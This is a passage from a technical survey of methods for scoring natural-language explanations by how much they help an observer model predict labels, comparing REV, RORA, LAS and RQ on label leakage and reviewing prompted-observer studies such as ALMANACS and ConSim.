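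Researchers can estimate V-information by fine-tuning two models, one to predict labels from inputs and the other from empty strings, and comparing their losses on new items. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also calculated the difference for single items. This difference can be negative if the input lowers the predicted probability of the correct label, but V-information for a whole distribution can't be negative because the model family must include models that ignore the input.

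They also found that the estimate is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. When they trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, V-information was at its lowest by the end, although accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models assigned less probability to the correct labels well before they began to predict wrong ones. A score based on V-information therefore depends on when training stops.

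To evaluate explanations, researchers need the information beyond some baseline, and John Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to cover this in 2021. If the baseline is the input, the score is the log-probability version of the simulatability gain:

log p(label | input and explanation) − log p(label | input)

*Chart-RVR* (2025) still applies this plain gain to a model's reasoning about charts, with a large vision-language model as the observer. But the formula doesn't correct for leakage. In the water hose example, "the answer is garage" would raise the label's probability almost to 1 and score close to the maximum.

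### REV: compare with a vacuous explanation

Chen, Brahman and colleagues, who proposed *REV*, changed the baseline. They start from a vacuous explanation, b, and measure what the real explanation, r, adds to it:

1. Turn the input and the label into a statement. For the question of where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh and the label "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
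2. Train one observer, g′, to predict the gold label from b alone. Train another, g, to predict it from b together with a human explanation.
3. For each explanation under evaluation, build b from the input and the label that the explanation accompanies, and compare the probabilities that the two observers give that label, y.

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The score for a set of explanations is the average over all items. For commonsense questions, a T5 model trained for the purpose wrote the statements. For natural language inference, Chen and colleagues filled in a template, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", and had another model paraphrase the result so that the observers couldn't just learn the templates.

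Suppose g′ gives the label a probability of 0.6 after reading b. Three explanations could then produce these scores:

| Effect of the explanation | g′[b](y) | g[r, b](y) | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the label with something new | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Adds nothing to b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Points away from the label | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |

REV scores have no lower limit, but with a baseline probability of 0.6, no explanation can score above 0.51. One of the paper's examples is a question about where there is likely to be more than one desk drawer. The task model output "desk" and then generated an explanation that supports "office". That explanation's REV score was −4.75, enough to cancel out almost twelve explanations that score 0.41. A few contradictory explanations can therefore dominate an average, so it is worth reporting the distribution as well.

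### How REV ranked explanations

Chen and colleagues compared human explanations with those from three versions of T5-Large. The first version received the gold label and explained it. The second generated a label and then an explanation. The third generated an explanation, and the researchers then chose the label to which the model assigned the highest probability. They expected choosing the label this way to weaken its connection to the explanation.

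| Dataset | Human, gold label | Model, gold label supplied | Model, label first | Model, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

QuaRTz contains two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, and a general statement of the relationship serves as the explanation.

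On ECQA, all three metrics gave human explanations the highest scores. Vacuous explanations got low scores from REV but high ones from LAS and RQ. For the last two versions of the task model, LAS and RQ, unlike REV, gave higher scores to the explanations that came before the label.

The researchers showed crowdworkers all four explanations for each of 230 ECQA questions to see how people would rank them. Three workers judged whether each explanation justified its answer. If most said yes, they rated how much it added beyond the question and answer, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough). Otherwise the explanation scored −1. The average ratings ranked the explanations in the same order as REV.

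This supports REV, but only weakly. The human ranking of the four sources differs from the LAS and RQ ranking in just one pair, and the REV scores for that pair differ by only 0.024 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues did, though, find the same order with four different observer models. They left vacuous explanations out of the human study because they had trained the workers to recognise them, so the study doesn't test the comparison REV was designed for.

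REV also gives more detail than LAS and RQ about individual explanations. For 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for gold labels, the sign of REV agreed 80% of the time with human judgements of whether the explanation supported the label. LAS gave 56% of these explanations a gain of zero, and RQ gave 60% a gain of zero. These zeros are mostly uninformative because the observer may have predicted the labels from the question alone.

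### When the baseline reveals too much or too little

REV can only measure what b leaves uncertain about the label. If g′ assigns the label a probability of 0.99 from b alone, even an explanation that raises it to 1 scores just −log 0.99, or about 0.01. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main objection to REV. The vacuous explanation b contains the label by design, so g′ can easily predict the label from it, which prevents even a good explanation from scoring well.

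The danger is greatest for tasks with a few fixed labels. A paraphrased baseline such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" nearly gives away the label "entailment". This might account for the very low scores on e-SNLI, which Chen and colleagues attribute to explanations that follow templates instead of giving reasons. But it can't be the whole cause, because human explanations and those from the model that received the gold label share the same baselines and so have the same room for improvement. Human explanations gained 0.075 on average, so there was at least that much room, but the model's explanations gained only about a tenth as much.

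On datasets with open-ended answers, b has the opposite problem. The observers receive neither the question nor the answer options, so g′ must identify which words in the statement are the answer. On QuaRTz, the average gain of 1.392 means that g′ gave the gold label a typical probability of at most 25% (assuming natural logarithms), even though the statement contained the label. Choosing at random between the two options would give it 50%. An explanation can therefore score well just by showing which words are the answer.

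Some of the paper's own examples suggest that this happens. Asked to explain why old pictures are kept in the attic, the task model wrote, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept." This is vacuous in the ordinary sense, but its REV score is 0.34, slightly above the 0.32 of a human explanation about eating hot dogs at a baseball stadium. Another explanation, which just repeats a question about watching a film with friends and puts the answer, "fun", at the end, scores 1.47.

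Chen and colleagues also tested sentences from a knowledge base that contain the gold label but have little to do with the question. Across 250 ECQA items, these sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations of the same items. The scores were close for some items, despite the clear difference in averages. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, and the human explanation scored 0.48.

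Jiang and colleagues report a related weakness in REV. Explanations that merely restated the question scored 0.436, the highest REV score they report for any set of explanations. A human judge has already read the question and would gain nothing from seeing it restated, but the question is new information for REV's observers.

### RORA: make the observer ignore the leak

RORA uses the input as the baseline again, so the observer can read the question. Jiang and colleagues treat an explanation as a mixture of leaking and non-leaking information, and try to measure only what the non-leaking part adds. Because the two are usually hard to separate within a sentence, they train an observer that doesn't rely on the leaking information, rather than deleting it from the explanation.

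One StrategyQA question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists these facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. If someone added "The answer is True," the explanation would also restate the label.

To find the words that leak the label, RORA trains a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues want this model to be weak, so that it learns shortcuts such as "True" and can't follow the facts about horses. For StrategyQA, they used FastText, a simple word-based classifier. Integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributed to the model's predictions by adding up the word's effect as the input changes gradually from a blank to the actual text. They average these contributions over the whole dataset and mark every word above a threshold as leaking.

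RORA uses a T5 model trained to fill gaps in explanations, given the label, the input and the rest of the explanation. The researchers blank out the marked words and have T5 fill the gaps once for each possible label, which produces one version of the dataset for "True" and another for "False". In the "True" version, the added sentence should always read "The answer is True", even for questions whose correct label is False, so it no longer helps predict the label. The facts about horses should stay the same in both versions, since T5 can fill any gaps in them from the question and the surrounding text.

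The grammar around a gap can reveal what was there, so the simpler method of leaving gaps blank can still leak the label. In "he did [blank] ride", the missing word is probably "not", because otherwise the sentence would more likely have said "he rode". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can exploit such clues. They also show that training on the original explanations alongside blanked ones wouldn't solve the problem. An observer could do as well as possible on both sets without learning to ignore the leak, by following it where it is present and using the reasons where it is missing.

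**Train on all the versions together.** The observer learns to predict the original label from the input and the rewritten explanation. Its training uses invariant risk minimisation, a method that favours patterns that hold in every version of the data:

training loss = Σ over versions [prediction loss + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is the rate at which the prediction loss changes as w, a number that multiplies the observer's output scores, moves away from 1. Predictions become more confident when w is above 1 and less confident when it is below 1. An observer that relies on "The answer is True" will be overconfident in the "True" version, so lowering w would reduce its loss. The slope is therefore not zero, and the observer incurs a penalty. An observer that relies on facts with the same relationship to the label in both versions can be well calibrated in both and avoid the penalty. The setting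 λ controls the weight of the penalty.

A second observer learns to predict the label from the input without any explanation. The final score uses the original, unedited explanations from a test set:

RORA = average of [log p(label | input and explanation) − log p(label | input)]

This uses the same formula as the plain gain and changes only how the first observer is trained. If the question alone gives the label a probability of 0.6, and an explanation with facts about horses raises it to 0.75, the item scores log(0.75/0.6), or 0.22. If the explanation is only "The answer is True", the probability should stay at 0.6 and the score at zero.

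### The metrics on deliberately leaky explanations

To compare the metrics, Jiang and colleagues created explanations whose leakage they controlled. They took human explanations and added a sentence stating the answer to the end of each one. They also used that sentence alone, and generated vacuous statements from the question and answer. In their view, a good metric should give human explanations similar scores with and without the added sentence, and should score both versions well above the sentence alone and the vacuous statements.

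The table shows results with T5-Base observers, except in the DeBERTa row, which uses a different language model. The "plain gain" row shows results without RORA's three steps.

| Dataset and metric | Human | Human plus leak | Vacuous | Leak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **StrategyQA** | | | | |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Plain gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
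| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| **ECQA** | | | | |
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. LAS and RQ are differences in accuracy, while the others are differences in log probability.

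RORA meets the researchers' standard on both datasets. On StrategyQA, its three steps reduce the score of a bare leak from 0.673 to 0.038 but barely change the score of human explanations (0.121 to 0.115). On ECQA, the bare leak scores close to zero, but vacuous explanations still score 0.325, not far below the 0.398 that RORA gives to the human explanations in CoS-E. The CoS-E explanations are notoriously poor, but the small gap also suggests that RORA doesn't remove all of the leakage.

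LAS does badly because of its formula. On StrategyQA, the observer recovered every label from the added sentence, which left the non-leaking group empty and LAS undefined. On ECQA, LAS was 0.506 for "the answer is" sentences and 0.365 for human explanations. Since LAS is defined there, the observer must have missed the label in at least a few of the "the answer is" sentences, and those few count for half the score. RQ rewards any explanation that makes the gold label clear.

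REV does well on ECQA, where its scores follow the same pattern as RORA's. Jiang and colleagues point out that its observers don't see the answer options there, so an explanation can't reveal the label as easily. On StrategyQA, REV gives a bare leak such as "The answer is True" 0.147 and human explanations −0.038. The vacuous baseline there is a statement like "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", which reveals the label less plainly than the leak does, so the leak still counts as new information. Because the leak leaves almost nothing to guess, 0.147 is probably close to the highest score any set of explanations could get.

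The test favours RORA because the researchers designed the metric to meet the same standard they used to judge it. FRAME used the opposite standard, under which a restated label had to outscore every other explanation. The choice between them depends on whether the evaluation is meant to reward consistency between explanation and output, as FRAME does, or reasons, as RORA does.

### Agreement with human judgements

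The synthetic explanations leak the label far more crudely than most real ones, so Jiang and colleagues also had four language models explain the gold answers to StrategyQA questions. Crowdworkers gave three ratings to each explanation for 229 questions, on a scale from −1 (doesn't justify the answer) to 3 (adds sufficient information).

| Source | Human rating | RORA | Plain gain | REV | LAS | RQ |
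|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 |

REV nearly reverses the order in which people rank the four models. RORA matches the human order, but so do RQ and the plain gain, which don't adjust for leakage. Removing the leaks therefore wasn't necessary to find the best explainer in this group. RORA's scores are between 35% and 44% lower than the plain gains, which suggests that words associated with the label accounted for a good part of what the observer learned. Some of the explanations do end by stating the answer.

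On StrategyQA, RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation still accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, so RORA is more suitable for comparing large sets of explanations than for judging one. REV's result shouldn't be generalised to other datasets, because its baseline works poorly on StrategyQA and Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement on ECQA.

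### Settings that change the RORA score

A researcher using RORA must choose how readily to mark words as leaking and how strongly to penalise the observer for using them. Jiang and colleagues tested both choices on StrategyQA, with DeBERTa as the observer.

The RORA paper tested five thresholds for marking words. As the threshold fell from 0.1 to 0.01, RORA marked more words and the score for vacuous explanations dropped to about zero. Human explanations with an added leak scored higher than those without it at first, then slightly lower. Marking too many words did little harm, because T5 usually put the same word back unless it was strongly associated with the label.

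The penalty weight λ has to be chosen carefully. With λ = 1, the added leak still raised the score of human explanations. The scores with and without the leak converged as λ rose to 20. Above 100, the observer also started to ignore useful information, and all the scores fell towards zero. The researchers used λ = 10 for their main results.

Researchers can check these settings on a new dataset by repeating the synthetic test, in which they add a plain statement of the label to some human explanations and also score that statement by itself. If the addition raises the score, the observer is still using the leak. If the statement and the human explanations both score near zero, the penalty may be too strong, or the explanations may be poor. DeBERTa gave the human explanations on StrategyQA more than three times the score that T5 did, so a RORA score means little unless the observer is named.

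When a leak and a reason depend on the same word, no choice of settings can fully separate them. In "A girl is not a boy", the word "not" is strongly associated with contradiction. The small model could mark it as leaking, and T5 might then replace it when rewriting the explanation for another label, which would destroy the reason. Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on commonsense questions but not on e-SNLI, where explanations of this kind are common.

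### Related scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses the same components, often to train models rather than to evaluate explanations. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards each step in a model's reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. This is again the plain gain, so a step that simply states the answer could receive a large reward.

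Other methods are designed to discount shortcuts. In *Dr. Free* (2026), one model writes questions to train search agents and earns a reward when the retrieved evidence makes the answer more likely. The reward subtracts the answer's likelihood under the strongest of several shortcuts, such as having only part of the evidence. REV could use the same approach. Suppose the label's probability is 0.5 given the question, 0.8 given a vacuous statement and 0.9 given the explanation. The vacuous statement is the stronger baseline, so the explanation gains log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. An explanation that only restates the question would gain nothing, but the ceiling would remain, because a stronger baseline leaves less room for an explanation to raise the label's probability.

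*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) takes the opposite view, treating a large gain as evidence of a leak. It trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can answer them more easily, and penalises a rewrite that increases the predictability of the correct answer too much. This discourages the rewriter from inserting the answer, but the same rule applied to explanations would also penalise a conclusive reason.

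A more direct approach is to check whether the reasoning states the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how useful part of one model's reasoning is to another model, then removes the credit if that part already states the answer. For mathematics problems, it searches for fixed patterns such as a boxed final answer. For multiple-choice science questions and questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for admission to American law schools, a language model detects stated answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. A reason that only implies the answer can keep its credit, which RORA doesn't guarantee. However, this approach may miss paraphrases of the answer.

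*Believing without Seeing* (2025), a vision-language paper, uses a version of REV's idea that needs no training. It has GPT-4o list any information in an explanation that isn't equivalent to the statement it supports, and counts the explanation as informative if the list isn't empty. This avoids the ceiling problem, but an explanation can pass by including a single irrelevant fact, and the result doesn't show how much the explanation helps.

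Length may also affect scores based on V-information. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in explanations and their average length across seven datasets. With so few datasets, two extreme ones could account for most of the correlation. SST-2, a set of short movie reviews, scored −0.222 and the mathematics dataset GSM8K scored 0.178, while the other five were close to zero. The comparison is also between tasks, so it doesn't show that padding an explanation would raise its score. Someone comparing a verbose explainer with a concise one should still report the lengths.

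### False explanations and supplied labels

Neither metric checks whether an explanation is true. Chen and colleagues added increasing noise to their task model's input and kept scoring its explanations. One example was a question about what happens if you do housework all day. Without noise, the model answered "get tired", the gold label, and its explanation scored 1.36. With heavy noise, it answered "backache", and its explanation, which defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33. The definition is nonsense, but it is new information connected with the label.

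REV scores can also differ from accuracy in larger samples. Chen and colleagues used REV to score step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but GPT-3's average REV score was 0.92 and LaMDA's was 0.99. Both models usually gave reasons for whatever they answered. The human ratings in the RORA study don't measure factual accuracy either, because the instructions told workers to ignore factual errors. Measuring accuracy requires a separate check, such as the one in *Believing without Seeing*, which uses another model to assess whether an explanation agrees with common sense.

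The choice of label is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain a particular model's behaviour. In the RORA study, the four language models explained answers that the researchers supplied. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, and the supplied answer was "True". GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer wasn't accurate. This reply is a strong clue that GPT-3.5 would have answered "False", so it would help an observer predict the model's output. But RORA scores how well an explanation supports the supplied answer, and this reply doesn't support "True".

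Showing a model the answer may also encourage leakage. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning that a model wrote with and without seeing the answer. The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of cases when the model could see it, and in 26.6% when it couldn't. Telling the model to derive the answer first reduced the 47.4% to 36.0%.

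REV can score a label that the task model chose, but its observers are trained only on gold labels and human explanations. They can detect when an explanation supports a label in the way human explanations do, but they have not been trained on patterns specific to the task model. To measure simulatability, a researcher could train both of RORA's observers on the task model's outputs and explanations, with those outputs as the labels to predict. Neither paper tests this, and the observers might adapt to degenerate explanations and still predict labels from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened with LAS, whose observer is trained this way and which responded less than REV to noise in the input.

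## Using a prompted language model as the observer

LAS, REV and RORA all use observers trained on a dataset's labels and explanations. A prompted language model instead works from written instructions and a few examples. To measure the input-only baseline, researchers only have to prompt the model again without the explanation.

A prompted language model can often do the task without an explanation, a concern that Chan and colleagues raised about pretrained observers in FRAME. Current language models are far better at common classification tasks than the T5-Base observers that FRAME tested, so these models need an explanation even less.

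### ALMANACS: questions without a right answer

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, an early benchmark that uses a prompted language model as the observer. They avoided questions with objectively correct answers, reasoning that an explanation that teaches calculus would help an observer predict a good model's answers to calculus questions without revealing anything about the model.

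The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. Each topic has 15 templates, and each template describes a scenario with five gaps, each filled with one of 15 phrases. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single individual, and the phrases determine who these people are and what might follow from saving them. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so an observer can't succeed by averaging the answers to similar training questions. The researchers also selected the templates on which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was worst at predicting the answers.

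GPT-4 was the observer, and the task models were two open language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the task model's probability of answering yes. In the explanation conditions, it also saw an explanation for each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question. It then predicted the task model's probability of answering yes to the test question. The table shows GPT-4's average error, measured as KL divergence (zero is a perfect prediction).

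| Explanations of the ten examples | Flan-Alpaca (3B) | Vicuna (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The task model's free-text explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words selected by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Mills and colleagues concluded that no method reliably did better than the control without explanations. Vicuna's free-text explanations did worse mostly because of one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

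To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations, the researchers replaced the task model with a simple formula that assigned a weight to each gap. Without an explanation, GPT-4's error was 0.54. A vague description of which gaps mattered and in which direction reduced it to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore apply an informative explanation to new questions, at least for a very simple model.

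The explanations from the real task models may have contained too little information for the observer to apply. The lists of important words included "would", "choose" and fragments of "postpone". The free-text explanations discussed the given scenario, not how the answer would change in a different one.

Ten people also made predictions for a sample of questions from five topics. Across the sample, no type of explanation clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, free-text explanations and lists of important words helped them, while GPT-4 predicted just as well without them. A test with a prompted observer can therefore miss a benefit that people would get from an explanation.

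The scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 and both task models are several generations old. The check with a known formula is still a good way to test a new observer.

### ConSim: replacing class names with neutral labels

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used prompted language models as observers to compare concept-based explanations. These explanations identify directions, called concepts, in a classifier's internal representations. They describe each concept with a few words, such as those that activate it most strongly, and estimate how much it contributes to an output.

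The test has three phases:

1. The observer reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the task model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without any explanation of them.

Each set of 40 texts contained 20 that the task model had classified correctly and 20 that it had misclassified. The texts included film reviews, tweets labeled by emotion, and short biographies labeled by profession. The main observer was GPT-4o-mini, which handled more than 23,000 prompts for about $7. Most researchers could not run a study of that size with human observers.

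With the real class names in the prompt, Poché and colleagues found no reliable difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that the observer, GPT-4o-mini, was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They ran the same tests again with neutral labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. An observer that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label the task model uses for surgeons. With neutral labels, explanations clearly improved the predictions.

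The method could also rank techniques for finding concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models, while two other techniques scored below the no-explanation baseline in the main experiment. The researchers cautioned that there was no proof human observers would produce the same ranking.

### The 2026 replication

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the ConSim experiments and extended them to two more types of explanation. They used six datasets, covering professions, film reviews, news topics and emotions, and one existing classifier for each dataset.

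The three types of explanation were concepts, word attributions (each word's contribution to an output, calculated with LIME) and free-text explanations. A separate language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote the free-text explanations rather than the classifiers themselves, so the results provide little evidence about models that explain their own outputs.

The researchers compared seven kinds of prompt. Every prompt contained the task description and the real class names, but no explanation of the text whose label the observer had to predict.

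| Prompt | 20 examples with outputs | Explanations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | None | – |
| Examples only | Yes | None | – |
| Class concepts | No | Important concepts for each class | Task only |
| Class concepts and examples | Yes | Important concepts for each class | Examples only |
| All concepts | Yes | Concepts for each class and each example | Examples only |
| Word attributions | Yes | Important words in each example | Examples only |
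| Free text | Yes | A written explanation for each example | Examples only |

The researchers used four language models as observers: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 50 sets of 40 texts for each task and averaged the scores in groups of five sets, so each score in the analysis is based on 100 predictions.

As in the original study, half the texts in each set were ones the task model had misclassified. The observer's expected score is therefore:

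Score = ½ × (agreement on correct outputs) + ½ × (agreement on errors)

An observer that always gives the gold label scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, as in Hase and Bansal's balanced test. An observer that scores 0.7 must match at least 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the errors, because errors carry half the weight and matching every correct output contributes only 0.5. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match 50% of the errors.

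On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 with the task-only prompt, which included no explanations or outputs from the task model. They still reproduced a large share of its mistakes. Presumably, some of the texts the task model got wrong were ambiguous and the observer misread them in the same way, and some may have had a wrong gold label. A high score on a balanced sample therefore doesn't show that the observer has learned anything about the task model from the prompt.

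### Small gains and one reversal

Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 averaged between about 0.64 and 0.68 with every kind of prompt. Concepts generally added only one to three percentage points. The table shows which explanations made a statistically significant difference.

| Observer | Three prompts with concepts | Word attributions | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | All three higher | Higher | No significant difference |
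| Gemma-4-12B | Two higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Phi-4 | All three higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two lower | Lower | Lower |

With Llama-3.1-8B, every type of explanation lowered the average score. Poché and colleagues note that Llama agreed less with the task models overall, and suggest that its weaker abilities may be part of the reason. They add that the results look much more consistent without it. But excluding an observer because its results differ would hide the experiment's finding that the results depend on the observer.

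### The shortcut hypothesis

To explain the small gains, Poché and colleagues propose that the observers predict mainly from their own knowledge of the classification task, and that explanations change their predictions only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis.

The clearest support comes from the IMDB film reviews, where the observers classified the reviews instead of simulating the task model. With the task-only and class-concept prompts, every observer gave the gold label for more than 90% of the reviews. Across all the prompts, the observers agreed with the task model only 45% to 53% of the time, about what an observer that always gave the gold label would score.

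The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence that a biography was not a dentist's. Qwen's average score on these biographies was 0.712 with either method.

Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the observer had to separate similar labels such as anger and annoyance. This fits the hypothesis, since an observer should rely more on other information when it can't easily classify a text itself. Telling the observer to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores.

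These results don't prove the hypothesis. The explanations may have contained little that the observers couldn't infer from the texts, so even careful reading would have helped little. Poché and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their evidence doesn't establish that the observers didn't use the explanations. They consider a shared weakness in the test more plausible than separate failures of three types of explanation, but they don't rule out separate failures.

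Their figures also show that the prompts had some effect, since any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction for only 77% to 90% of the texts, depending on the pair. A net gain of one to three points could therefore combine many corrected predictions with almost as many that became wrong. Testing the observer with an explanation known to be informative, like the exact weights in ALMANACS, would help separate the two interpretations, because the problem would lie with the observer if it did not use even that.

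The four observers had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it might also solve more tasks without them.

### A baseline that only names the class

Neutral labels were meant to stop the observer from solving the task directly. The replication tested them with a deliberately empty explanation that uses the class names as concepts. For example, if the task model assigns a biography to the surgeon class, the explanation is the concept "surgeon".

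When the prompt shows the real class names, the explanation adds nothing, and Qwen's score differed from the no-explanation baseline by only 0.2 points. With neutral labels, the same explanation scored 13.8 points above that baseline and 2.2 points above the best real concept method, a sparse autoencoder.

The explanation succeeds because it links "Class_0" to "surgeon". The observer can then classify each new biography itself and translate its answer into the neutral label. It has learned what the labels mean, but nothing about how the task model chooses between them.

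This is a form of label leakage, even though the observer never sees an explanation of the text it is classifying. The explanations it saw earlier revealed what the labels mean.

The result also weakens the evidence that concepts help when the labels are neutral. The sparse autoencoder's concepts raised Qwen's score by about 11.6 points, less than the bare class names did. Some of that gain may reflect real information about the task model, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" identify the dentist class just as well.

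### Feature attributions and self-generated explanations

In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reported much larger gains with a prompted observer. It compared explanations that three language models wrote for their own answers with sentences built from feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer.

The task model answered questions about short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The researchers made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw the task model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second. It did this without an explanation of the first answer, then with one. This setup is a version of counterfactual simulatability.

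The attribution method MExGen found the most influential sentence and word by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. A fixed template then presented the sentence, the word or both. In a fourth condition, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose. The task models also wrote their own explanations, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it.

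The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
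| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The attribution method selected useful evidence. For Llama, the most influential sentence added 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a randomly chosen one. Step-by-step reasoning helped even more, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. When the observer read a different model's reasoning, it still got 79% to 98% of the gain from the task model's own reasoning. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

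This pattern may have a simpler cause. In the formal description of the experiment, the observer receives the passage, but the published prompts contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini didn't have the passage, any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage could have helped it answer the second question.

One of the printed examples fits this interpretation. The second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without an explanation, the observer guessed 1890. Given the task model's reasoning that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

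It could also explain why fluent prose did so badly. One influential sentence in the paper states that Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version mentions only the patent, so it would be less useful for answering a second question about the invention.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the observer the passage but withheld the explanations at test time. They trained small student models to imitate the task models, as Pruthi and colleagues had done. Training on sentence attributions no longer produced large gains, changing the share of exact matches by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised the share by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, so the reasoning seems to contain something a student can learn and apply to new questions.

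The choice of observer also affected the results. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the observer for Llama's explanations, step-by-step reasoning still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points. But the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

### Designing a test with a prompted observer

The sample should contain more of the task model's errors than a random sample would. Suppose the task model is 90% accurate, and an explanation helps the observer predict an extra 30% of its errors. In a random sample, the score rises by 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. If half the items are errors, it rises by 15 points, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. The researcher should report agreement on correct and incorrect outputs separately. Readers can then weight the two figures by 0.9 and 0.1 to get the score for normal use.

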